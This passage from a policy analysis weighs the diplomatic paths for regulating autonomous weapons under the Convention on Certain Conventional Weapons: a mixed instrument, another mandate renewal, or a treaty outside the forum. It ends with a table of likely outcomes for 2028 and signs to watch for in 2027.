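Switzerland, Norway and France support a mixed package of binding and non-binding elements, but Russia and the United States would have to accept at least some binding rules. The easiest to accept would be a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, since their use would already be unlawful. Even this could be hard for Turkey, which does not want a new text to bind it to treaties it has not joined. Brazil and Austria would also have to accept that the provisions on human control would go in the non-binding part, where they would be weakest. Governments discussed a mixed instrument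 for several hours in November but could not agree on it.

Renewing the mandate again would need the least agreement. Ireland, Brazil and Austria said in September that merely continuing the discussions was unacceptable, and the ICRC told the same meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Two months later the parties accepted two more years of discussions without a promise of a treaty. They could do so again in 2028, particularly if the GGE has a half-finished draft and its members can say they need only a little longer. The American five-year timetable would take the work to 2031.

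Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the parties could not agree, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Brazil would have to abandon the forum it calls the best path to meaningful rules, though it has also said the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed". South Africa would have to drop its objection to moving the talks, and France would have to give up its strong preference for the CCW. A government would also have to launch the process, as Norway did for cluster munitions, but in September Norway was still asking for a mandate within the CCW. António Guterres, who pressed for a treaty as UN Secretary-General, leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may give the subject less attention.

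| Result in 2028 | How likely | Signs to watch for in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by all parties | Possible, if the text is weak | The chair's draft avoids "shall"; Brazil and Austria propose amendments to a non-binding text instead of rejecting it |
| Declaration by a group | Fairly likely if the GGE fails | France, Germany or another sponsor circulates promises about its own armed forces and looks for co-signatories |
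| Protocol | Unlikely | Russia agrees to "negotiate"; the draft includes clauses on ratification and entry into force; parties submit a proposal under Article 8 |
| Mixed package | Unlikely, but easier than a full protocol | The GGE divides its draft into legal rules and good practices, and the United States proposes wording for the legal rules |
| Another renewal | The most likely single result | The GGE reaches the annual meeting of 2027 without a complete draft; disputes over observers or the agenda take up its sessions |
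| Another forum | Possible, more probably after 2028 than before | The General Assembly sets up its own negotiations, or a government offers to host a conference |

Some of these outcomes could occur together. In 2028 the parties could give the GGE more time while France, Germany and other states publish a declaration. Russia could not block the declaration, and supporters of a treaty could sign it without giving up their demand for one. It would go beyond the Paris text of 2025 only if its sponsors preferred a clear promise about human decisions to a longer list of signatories.
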